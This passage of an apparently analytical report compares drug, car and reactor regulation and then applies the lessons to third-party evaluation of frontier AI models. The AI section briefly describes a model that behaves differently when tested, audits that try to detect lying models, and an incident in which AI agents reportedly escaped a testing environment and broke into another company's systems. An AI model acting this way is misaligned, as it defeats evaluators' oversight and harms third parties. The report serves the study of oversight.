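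The commissioners told their staff to study the combined effect of these and other changes, and allowed them to readjust inspections if safety performance declines significantly. But with fewer inspections and fewer recorded findings, the NRC will have less evidence of a decline. Small faults are often the only sign of a weak maintenance program before something important breaks. The cut would be easier to judge if the NRC had chosen in advance which measurements would lead it to restore the inspections.

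Two senior Democrats in Congress, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, asked the agency for such thresholds on September 18. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they count 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents in the wider overhaul and question whether the NRC has considered the cumulative effect on safety.

### New requirements for old plants

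The NRC's power to order backfits at already licensed plants is unusual among the three regimes. For example, backup cameras became compulsory for new cars in May 2018, but cars built before then never had to have them.

As the courts required, the NRC does not weigh costs against benefits when a plant needs a backfit for adequate protection. For other backfits, the rule in eCFR's *Backfitting* normally requires a substantial increase in safety that justifies the cost, including the cost of shutting the plant during the work. The NRC can also skip this analysis if the plant breaks an existing requirement, or if the agency redefines how much protection is adequate. In an emergency, it can order the change first and document its reasons later. The operator can usually choose how to comply.

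The rule protects operators from repeated small demands, but it can discourage the agency from acting on a hazard whose size it cannot yet estimate. In September 2026 the NRC proposed to update how it imposes new requirements on existing plants and what operators must report about non-emergency events (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

The nuclear industry also reviews its own plants. In peer reviews that began after Three Mile Island, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends experienced people from other plants to each site. The institute rates the plants but keeps its reports confidential. Confidentiality may make managers franker, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether they fix the problems reviewers find.

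### What lawsuits add

Lawsuits can uncover hazards as well as punish companies for them. Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, and her parents sued GM. An engineer working for their lawyer took apart old and new ignition switches and found that GM had changed the design. In 2013 the family learned of this change, which NHTSA had failed to discover in six years.

Whether an injured person can sue depends partly on what the regulator has already decided. In *Wyeth v. Levine*, FDA's approval of the label did not protect the maker of the anti-nausea drug. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court had barred most similar claims about medical devices that had premarket approval. The cases came out differently because Congress had forbidden states to add their own safety requirements for devices but not for prescription drugs.

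The 1966 car safety law says that meeting a federal standard does not excuse a company from liability, but the Supreme Court found an exception in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier was injured in a 1987 Honda Accord that had no driver's airbag and argued that Honda should have installed one. The Court rejected her claim five to four because the Department of Transportation had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags, automatic belts and other devices during those years, and a verdict for Geier would have taken away that choice. A carmaker thus gets more protection when the government meant to give carmakers a choice than when it merely set a minimum.

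Reactors have their own compensation system under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a damaged plant pays claims from its insurance, up to $500 million. If that runs out, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the remaining cost, up to about $158 million per reactor. The law caps liability at the combined total, roughly $16 billion, and leaves Congress to decide how to cover anything more.

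If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the companies would therefore pay about 16 percent of it. In Shavell's model, such a cap weakens their reason to take care, so safety depends more on the NRC. But sharing the cost gives each company a reason to worry about badly run plants elsewhere, which makes the industry's peer reviews more credible.

Lawsuits did less to correct the problem with Vioxx. Merck faced about 27,000 of them and won most of the cases that reached a jury, partly because no one could prove what had caused a particular person's heart attack. It settled most of the rest for $4.85 billion in 2007, three years after the drug left the market.

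### Harms that no recall can undo

Suppose a defect in a car kills two people a month. NHTSA and the carmaker take a year to find it, and the recall then repairs 70 percent of the cars. The defect kills 24 people in the first year and about 65 in the next nine. Without the recall it would have killed 240 over the ten years, so the recall saves about 150 lives. If a different fault kills 240 people in a single accident, a recall can't prevent those deaths, even if the fault is found the next day.

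Regulators of such hazards have to learn from failures that nearly caused a disaster. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and they found the open valve in time. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers. It had not done so by March 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, and the operators there made the same mistake.

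Some harms from AI would be equally hard to reverse. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as happened with two models in June 2026, but nobody can recall every copy of a model whose weights are public. Switching a model off also does not erase weapon instructions that a user has already saved. Reports of completed attacks would come too late to prevent this kind of harm, so a regulator would also need reports of attempts that safeguards stopped and failures that did no damage.

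## Who checks the tests that firms run themselves?

FDA, NHTSA and the NRC all depend on evidence that companies produce and pay for, including test results and accident reports, so each agency has ways of checking it. FDA wrote its rules for animal laboratories after finding that it could not trust studies from the country's largest private one.

### Industrial Bio-Test and the rat studies

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals. Rosner and Markowitz (2023), in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*, report that IBT ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35 to 40 percent of all tests by private American laboratories.

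The drug company Syntex relied on an IBT study that gave naproxen, an arthritis drug, to rats for 22 months. It was apparently the only long-term study of whether the drug caused cancer. FDA approved naproxen in March 1976. In June, two FDA scientists and an investigator examined the study at IBT. According to testimony in the U.S. Senate's *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977* (1977), original records were missing, the identities of some animals were in doubt, and IBT had not told Syntex about all the tumors it saw. FDA's reviewers could not have found the unreported tumors in the application, because Syntex did not have the full count.

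FDA officials testified that they would not have approved the drug if they had known. But Syntex was entitled to a hearing before FDA could withdraw the approval, so Naprosyn was still on sale in March 1977, and FDA did not expect results from a repeat study until late 1978. Nobody had shown that naproxen caused cancer, and it remains a common painkiller today, but FDA lacked the evidence it thought it had. FDA also asked IBT for a list of every study the laboratory had run on products the agency regulated. IBT supplied only a partial list, and FDA had no legal power to demand the rest.

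Some of IBT's customers knew more than Syntex apparently did. Rosner and Markowitz, who have been expert witnesses in lawsuits against the chemical company Monsanto, draw on its internal documents. In 1975 IBT sent Monsanto a draft report that called one of Monsanto's industrial chemicals "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT made the change. A laboratory assistant later testified that Paul Wright, who directed the rat studies, had invented body weights to fill gaps in the records. Wright had come to IBT from Monsanto and returned in 1972.

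In 1983 a federal court convicted Wright and two other former IBT officials of fraud. EPA (1983) reported that it had registered some pesticides based on IBT's data, and that many of them then needed lengthy retesting.

### What FDA can check now

FDA issued its rules on good laboratory practice in December 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016), each animal study must have a director, and a quality assurance unit whose members take no part in the study must monitor it. The laboratory must keep its records so that an inspector can trace a number in the report back to a particular animal. FDA can disqualify a laboratory that breaks the rules. But the quality assurance staff work for the laboratory, and the drug company pays for the study.

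Trials in people have further controls. Since 2007 Congress has required sponsors to register most drug trials after Phase 1 in a public database soon after they begin, and usually to post the results, which makes failed trials harder to hide. In 2008 Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues examined 74 antidepressant trials that companies had submitted to FDA. The agency considered 38 of them positive. Journals had published all but one of those, but had reported only three of the other 36 as failures, so doctors who relied on journals did not see all the evidence FDA had.

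Sponsors also send data on individual patients to FDA, so the agency's statisticians can repeat the main analysis and see whether the result depends on a few patients or a single hospital. If one hospital reports much better results than the others, FDA can send an inspector there to compare the submitted data with the patients' charts.

Inspections can still miss fraud. Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker, had passed several FDA inspections before the agency discovered in 2005 that the company was falsifying test data on a large scale, according to Chromatography Online (2025). The fraud centered on the computer system that recorded the results. A printout can look sound even if an employee has altered the data behind it, so laboratories and inspectors now also review the electronic log of changes.

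### Volkswagen's software

Besides buying test cars from dealers, NHTSA picks equipment such as child seats at random from factories, distribution centers or shops, so companies cannot prepare special samples. NHTSA also warns companies that its published laboratory procedures may be milder than the standards, and advises them to test more strictly.

Beginning with the 2009 models, EPA certified Volkswagen diesel cars before sale without finding software that detected the official emissions test. In that test, a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The software detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, and switched the emission controls fully on. On the road it cut them back. Testing cars bought at retail in the same way would not have exposed Volkswagen, because the cars it sold had the same software as the ones it submitted.

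The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on the road. They put portable instruments in three cars, two of them Volkswagens. In results published in May 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed when the researchers ran the official test in a California government laboratory.

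Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update, but California regulators found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after EPA and California made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. Premarket approval failed to detect the fraud, but it gave regulators a strong means of forcing an admission. EPA then told carmakers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, without saying in advance what they would be.

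A regulator that picks its own cars thus also needs to vary its tests, as NHTSA argued in 2016 for automated vehicles.

### The reactor lid at Davis-Besse

Companies that build and run reactors have had to follow federal quality assurance rules since 1970. The rules' 18 criteria cover matters such as design checks, suppliers, test equipment and records. The staff who check quality must be independent enough of cost and schedule pressures to report problems. The NRC inspects some of the work and can also repeat a company's accident analysis with its own software. This can reveal a mistake in the company's calculation, but if the company has misdescribed the plant, the NRC's calculation will be wrong too.

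In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of certain reactors about cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor lid. Inspectors had found dangerous cracks at another plant. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, made its past inspections of the lid sound more complete than they were. Hardened boric acid had covered part of the lid, and nobody had properly examined the steel underneath. The NRC relied partly on the company's account when it agreed to delay the plant's shutdown.

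Workers found the hole in the lid by accident the following March, when a cracked tube they were repairing tipped sideways because the steel holding it had corroded away. The NRC deserves some credit for pressing for the inspection that led to the repair. But filters in the reactor building had been clogging with rust since 1999, and its inspectors knew this but didn't connect it to the lid. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency, and agreed to pay $28 million.

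Naprosyn and the Volkswagens had government approval, and Davis-Besse had an operating license. Approval required the companies to provide evidence, but it did not make that evidence independent. People found the problems when they examined evidence the companies had not selected for the regulator, such as a laboratory's original records or a car's exhaust on an ordinary road.

### Which controls exist for AI models

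Developers of frontier models run their own safety tests and increasingly invite third-party evaluators to run others. Some of the controls on drugs, cars and reactors have counterparts in this testing.

| Control | Closest counterpart for AI models | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory practice rules | A published standard, AEF-1, with minimum conditions for outside evaluations | No agency enforces it |
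| Trial registration | None | A developer can leave out tests with bad results |
| Patient-level data | Some evaluators can read the model's written reasoning | Few can examine the model's internal workings |
| Purchase at retail | Anyone can pay to test a public model | Nobody outside can buy a model in internal deployment |
| Resident inspectors | Evaluators embedded at the developer | The developer chooses and pays them |
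| Independent calculations by the regulator | Government tests of some models before release | They are voluntary |

The lack of registration matters because the result of a safety test depends on the prompts, tools and settings that the testers use. Suppose a dangerous model fails 90 percent of the time, whichever settings they choose. If a developer tries ten different settings, the chance that the model passes at least once is

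1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

A developer that reported only that pass would have told the truth about one test and hidden nine failures.

An evaluator can test a released model much as NHTSA tests a car from a dealer. However, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that limits on the number of requests can prevent a large enough test. A model that behaves differently when tested could also mislead an evaluator, much as Volkswagen's cars did.

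### How much evaluators can see

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to different words. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine everything inside the model and train it further.

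Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and they get it for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates and white-box access for models that are much more capable than earlier ones. They accept that evaluators could leak secrets, but think measures used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, could probably control the risk.

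How much access helps an auditor depends on the test. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a dishonest developer using 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. The developer sometimes replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different input, and an automated auditor had to spot the swaps. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive. When the auditor had to measure whether a classifier treated two groups differently, extra queries and computing power helped more than access did.

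In a third experiment, the auditor tried to detect lies by four large language models. Gaining some access to a model's hidden layers was crucial, but going deeper did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. The researchers had labeled examples to train their auditors on, and the classifiers were far simpler than a frontier model, so the results are only suggestive, but they fit the older cases. More tests can better measure a product that the company presents honestly, while catching a false submission usually takes access to something behind the submission.

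The investigation of a 2026 security breach at OpenAI was much more limited than FDA's visit to IBT. OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

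### Who pays the evaluator

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome evaluators working inside their companies. Outside experts replied with a letter, backed by Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for the arrangement, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

Anthropic said it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, but acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). NHTSA also uses private laboratories, but it pays them itself and chooses which cars they test. IBT's customers paid for its studies, and at least one customer edited the conclusions.

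Amodei has said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI has also endorsed editorial independence. Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026). The companies reasonably feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals, but the information a company most wants to protect may also be what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

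An independent official could settle disputes over what to withhold. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, Khan (2026) suggests that companies file a complete confidential report with a regulator, which could check what they had removed from the public version. Khan also doubts that there are enough qualified private auditors. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner than it could build and certify a private auditing industry. The government would have to compete with AI companies for experts, many of whom would have worked for those companies.

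Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating their own standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Such a body could collect fees from all its members and assign the evaluators, so that no developer chose its own. But the members would still share an interest in lenient tests.

Government testers would not depend on developers' fees, but they could come under political pressure. The Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is meant to be independent, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The Atomic Energy Commission did not depend on reactor companies for funding either, but it still tried to keep the failed emergency cooling test from the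 public.

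## What does each regime cost, and what does it prevent?

Checking a product takes money and time, whoever does it. Both are easiest to study when a law changes suddenly, as drug law did in 1962. Congress ended automatic clearance that year and required companies to prove that their drugs were effective.

### The drugs that never arrived

The economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious cost-benefit study of that change in 1973. Companies introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 through 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 through 1970. Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the law by projecting forward the earlier relationship between drug introductions and growth in the drug market. The projection stayed near the old level, so he attributed nearly all of the fall to the law.

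Peltzman also looked for benefits. If many useless drugs had reached the market before 1962, their sales should have dropped as doctors learned to avoid them, but he found little sign of this. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, he concluded that the law had not reduced the share of ineffective drugs, that it had doubled development costs, and that the missing drugs could have prevented sickness and death worth a net $300 million to $400 million a year.

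*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) commented on Peltzman's study, and the argument has continued since. The study's weakest assumption is that sales show whether a drug works. Many patients recover without help, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years and see good results. When the FDA reexamined products it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, it judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. Doctors had kept prescribing these products. Many were combinations or variants of older drugs, however, whereas Peltzman's study centered on new ingredients.

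The fall in new drugs also had other causes, since research became less productive in Britain too. Economists who compared the two countries found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the British trend shows what would have happened anyway, tighter American rules explain the remaining factor of two, which is a large effect but much smaller than the full sixfold fall.

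### Beta blockers and the drug lag

In the early 1970s William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, found that many drugs reached British patients years before they reached Americans. Critics called this the drug lag, and beta blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, became their main example. Britain had the beta blocker propranolol in 1965. The FDA approved it for irregular heartbeats in 1967, but not for high blood pressure until 1976.

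An American trial of 3,837 heart attack survivors, reported in 1981, showed what was at stake. Over about two years, 9.8 percent of the patients on a placebo died, compared with 7.2 percent of those on propranolol. If 300,000 survivors a year were suitable for treatment, the drug would save

300,000 × (0.098 − 0.072) = 7,800

of them. Each year of delay could therefore cost thousands of lives.

How many years of delay to count is less clear. FDA approved another beta blocker, timolol, for heart attack survivors in November 1981, about seven months after a Norwegian trial gave the first strong evidence that it saved lives. Counting a longer delay means assuming that doctors would have used these drugs widely on weaker evidence. American doctors could also have prescribed propranolol to these patients, since it was already on sale for other conditions. Wardell had estimated that practolol,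 a beta blocker sold in Britain but not in the United States, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

In a 1985 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, Dale Gieringer estimated that the FDA's delays led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade. Gieringer thought that the agency's extra caution, compared with foreign regulators, prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties over the same period. The first range is wide because it depends heavily on a few drugs and on when doctors would have adopted them.

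*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) also argues from off-label prescribing, in which doctors prescribe an approved drug for a use that FDA has not reviewed. If doctors do this well, the paper argues, they may not need FDA to judge effectiveness at all. But an off-label drug has already passed FDA's safety review, and trials for the approved use have shown doctors how to dose it. Off-label prescribing is therefore better evidence about whether FDA should review every new use than about whether it should review new drugs.

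FDA's lag behind Europe has since reversed. From 2001 through 2010, FDA took a median of 322 days to review a new drug, compared with 366 days at the European Medicines Agency. This comparison can't measure the delay caused by requiring approval, because both agencies require it.

### What a new drug costs to develop

Estimates of development cost run from a few hundred million dollars to $2.8 billion, mainly because researchers count different things.

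Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated development costs by combining public and proprietary data for 2000 to 2018. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, worked out what companies spend for each month a patient is in a trial, then applied that rate to 38 drugs the FDA approved in 2019. A third estimate comes from company filings on 63 of the 355 drugs the FDA approved from 2009 through 2018.

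| | Spending on the drug itself | With failed drugs and the cost of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Sertkaya and colleagues, mean | $173 million | $879 million |
| Mulcahy and colleagues, median | $150 million | $708 million |
| Mulcahy and colleagues, mean | $369 million | $1.31 billion |
| Company filings, median | $319 million | $985 million |
| Company filings, mean | $374 million | $1.34 billion |

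To account for failures, researchers divide the spending on a successful drug in each phase by the chance that a drug entering that phase wins approval. The estimate from company filings assumed that 13.8 percent of drugs entering Phase 1 succeed, so $10 million of Phase 1 spending on a successful drug becomes about $72 million per approval once failures are included. Assuming a success rate of about 10 percent instead raises the median cost per approved drug from $985 million to more than $1.4 billion.

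The cost of capital is the return investors could have earned elsewhere. At 10.5 percent a year, $100 million spent eight years before approval counts as $222 million. A slower process therefore costs more even if it requires no extra work.

A few expensive drugs raise the average cost of development. When Mulcahy and colleagues left out two of their 38 drugs, the mean fell from $1.31 billion to $950 million. The often-quoted $2.8 billion is also a mean, and companies supplied the confidential figures behind it, which outsiders cannot check.

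The cost of FDA approval is the cost of the extra testing and delay it causes, which nobody has measured directly. None of these figures measures it, because a company would test its drugs to some extent without the law, if only to persuade doctors and insurers to pay for them, and most drugs would still fail. FDA's fee for an application with clinical data, about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, is less than 1 percent of the lowest total in the table.

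### Whether speed lets more harm through

After Congress introduced user fees in 1992, FDA hired more reviewers and worked faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their upper limit on the harm was about 56,000 years of life, which assumes the fees caused all the damage from drugs that companies submitted in those years and later withdrew for safety reasons. On these estimates the extra speed was clearly worthwhile, although the figures leave out harm from drugs that stayed on sale.

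Approving a drug just before a review deadline may be riskier than approving it quickly. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, possibly because reviewers had rushed. FDA disputed the finding, as Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported. In 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined 222 drugs approved from 2001 through 2010, 71 of which had later safety problems such as a withdrawal or a new boxed warning, FDA's most prominent kind. These problems were about twice as frequent among drugs approved near a deadline, but only about half as frequent among drugs that FDA reviewed in under 200 days. Perhaps reviewers take longer when the evidence is unclear, which pushes those decisions toward the deadline.

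Accelerated approval has a clearer association with later warnings. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 through 2020. FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, and the first action came a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most actions added warnings to the label, but two drugs left the market because of safety problems. The study did not compare these drugs with cancer drugs given ordinary approval, though earlier studies it cites found more safety actions after expedited approval.

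A drug with more warnings is not necessarily more dangerous. FDA acted on 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, but on only 24 of the other 39. Either FDA asked for these analyses where it already suspected trouble, or researchers found more problems because they looked for them.

### How NHTSA counts lives saved

NHTSA has tried to add up the effects of nearly all its standards for cars and light trucks. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that safety technologies covered by the standards saved more than 860,000 lives from 1968 through 2019.

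NHTSA starts with statistics from real crashes to estimate how much each technology reduces the risk of death. Its analysts can then work backward from the people who died. If a device cuts the risk by a fraction *e*, and *D* people died despite having it, the device saved

*D* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

others. For example, if seat belts cut the risk by 45 percent and 1,100 people died wearing them, belts saved 1,100 × 0.45/0.55 = 900 people in similar crashes.

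Carmakers had installed some of this equipment voluntarily, so the analysts separated its effects from those of the standards.

| 1968–2019, in 2019 dollars | Attributed to the standards | Voluntary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 552,000 | 310,000 | 860,000 |
| Cost, including extra fuel | $0.59 trillion | $0.46 trillion | $1.05 trillion |
| Savings on medical care, lost work, damage and similar costs | $2.3 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $3.7 trillion |
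| Total benefit, including longer and healthier lives | $10.9 trillion | $6.4 trillion | $17.3 trillion |

NHTSA's press release *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with saving all 860,000 lives. The smaller number is still impressive. The standards cost about $1.1 million per life saved, even before counting the injuries they prevented.

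Even the smaller number may overstate the standards' effect. Seat belt use rose from under 15 percent in 1983 to over 80 percent in 2007, and the number of lives all the technologies saved each year rose from about 4,300 to 30,500. The standards put belts in cars, but state laws and publicity campaigns got people to wear them, and the cost estimate excludes those campaigns. The division between voluntary and required equipment is also partly a guess about what carmakers would have done without the standards. In 2007, five years before electronic stability control became compulsory on all new models, 20 percent of new cars and 49 percent of new light trucks already had it.

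### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

In 1975 Peltzman argued that the early car standards had saved no lives overall. According to Econlib, the required equipment included seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Peltzman theorized that drivers who feel safer take more risks. If a device makes each crash 20 percent less deadly for a car's occupants but drivers crash 25 percent more often, occupant deaths stay the same, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Pedestrians would be worse off, because the device does not protect them.

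To test this, Peltzman projected pre-1965 trends in road deaths into later years, allowing for things such as income and the number of young drivers, and found that actual deaths were no lower than projected. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) also reported evidence that drivers were taking more risks.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman's death rates combined different kinds of road user. More motorcycling, for example, would raise deaths even if car drivers behaved as before. After Robertson corrected for this, the results supported the standards. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* found Peltzman's equations too unstable to use for prediction. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with better data and found little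 or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but much less than the engineering gains.

Peltzman was probably right that some drivers take more risks in safer cars, but he probably overestimated the effect. Drivers are most likely to respond this way to equipment they can feel working. According to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015), an earlier NHTSA study found that 31 technologies reduced deaths, but antilock brakes were not among them.

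### Overdue rules and a smaller agency

Self-certification lets carmakers sell cars without waiting for approval, but a new safety standard can take years. In 2008 Congress gave NHTSA until 2011 to issue a rule improving drivers' view behind the car. NHTSA did not finish the rule, which requires backup cameras, until 2014, and it took full effect in 2018. The agency expected the cameras to prevent 58 to 69 deaths a year once every vehicle had one. The delay resembles the drug lag, except that carmakers were free to install cameras in the meantime, and many did.

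Other rules are even later. GAO (2022), the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NHTSA had finished only six of the 22 rules required by laws passed in 2012 and 2015. NHTSA (2024) reported that by December 2024 it had finished 34 of the 46 rules then required under those two laws and four of the 11 required by a 2021 law. That was still the latest official count in August 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026).

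NHTSA had 554 active employees in January 2026, down 30 percent from a peak of 790 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). Staffing doesn't explain all of its delays in writing rules. NHTSA blames some on the research that rules require, and GAO thought better scheduling would help. But the agency also says extra money from the 2021 law helped it complete 37 final rules in three years, so the staff cuts will probably slow it down.

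A shortage of staff also weakens the post-sale checks that self-certification relies on. Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023) reported that investigators complained of limited resources and too much correspondence. Even before the cuts, NHTSA wanted 26 more people for their office.

### Why reactors became expensive

The NRC bills applicants for its staff's time, at $318 an hour in fiscal 2025. A review that took 100,000 hours would cost about $32 million. In 2015, GAO estimated that designing and licensing a new type of reactor could cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including $50 million to $75 million in NRC fees. The applicant spends most of the rest on engineering and tests, many of which it would need anyway.

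These sums are small compared with the cost of construction. The two new Vogtle reactors cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. It therefore matters more how much the NRC's requirements add to the cost of building a plant.

American reactors completed in the 1980s cost far more than those completed in the early 1970s. The NRC tightened its rules in between, especially after Three Mile Island, but interest rates also rose, electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and many builders had little experience with the larger designs. If we simply compare costs before and after the accident, we wrongly attribute the effects of all these changes to the rules.

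In 2016, Jessica Lovering and colleagues compared reactor construction costs in seven countries, leaving out interest. Costs had risen steeply in the United States but fallen in South Korea, so rising costs are not inevitable. But South Korea differed in more than regulation, since one utility there repeatedly built similar plants. Critics also pointed out that leaving out interest hides much of the cost of delay.

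In a 2015 study of American and French reactors, Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel found that costs fell with experience only when the same firm repeatedly designed and managed the construction of the same model. Building fewer kinds of reactor at once also shortened construction and so reduced costs. The NRC contributed to the variety of American reactors by accepting a different design for almost every site, but utilities and vendors chose those designs.

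In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke nuclear plant costs into quantities of material, prices, wages and hours of work. They found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that increase. Labor productivity at recent plants was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

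Studies may miss some of the cost that regulation adds. If workers stand idle while engineers revise a drawing to satisfy the NRC, the accounts show low productivity, and a study may not trace it to a rule. The evidence supports the claim that regulation made reactors more expensive, but not that it explains most of the increase.

### One meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years

Nobody has shown that radiation from an American commercial power reactor killed a member of the public. This is an excellent record, but we can learn little from it about the license.

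Large American power reactors have had one core meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in about 5,000 reactor-years of operation. With one event, the 95 percent confidence range for the true meltdown rate runs from about 1 in 200,000 reactor-years to 1 in 900. The NRC's target of 1 in 10,000 is well inside that range, so the record cannot show whether the plants meet it.

Large releases of radiation are even harder to judge. By the rule of three, 5,000 reactor-years without one show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year, while the usual target is 1 in 100,000. Confirming that target directly would take 300,000 reactor-years without a large release, or more than 3,000 years for a fleet of 95 reactors.

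Even a precise accident rate would not separate the effect of licensing from that of everything else that keeps a reactor safe, such as containment buildings, the industry's peer reviews and the owner's fear of losing a plant worth billions. No country has a large fleet of unlicensed commercial reactors for comparison. The US Navy comes closest. It runs its reactors under its own strict oversight rather than an NRC license and has had no reactor accident in thousands of reactor-years, but its reactors are smaller and it trains every operator itself. Licensing also does not prevent every accident, since Japan had licensed the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima.

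### Comparing unlike things

Only the estimate for car regulation shows hundreds of thousands of lives saved, but it measures the effect of the safety standards, not of self-certification, so it isn't a reason to rank that regime first. European governments require much of the same equipment but approve each model before sale. Comparing the two procedures would require similar countries with the same standards and different ways of enforcing them. The United States has more than twice as many road deaths per person as the European Union, but Americans also drive more and in heavier vehicles, so this difference is weak evidence about who should certify a car.

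The harm from refusing approval also depends on what people use instead. A patient who can't get a new drug may get an older one or none, while a utility that can't build a reactor burns another fuel or builds something else. A 2007 study of European power plants estimated that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour and gas about 3. A large reactor produces around 8 terawatt-hours a year, so refusing to license one would lead to about 200 more deaths a year if coal replaced it, about 24 if gas did, and hardly any if wind or solar did.

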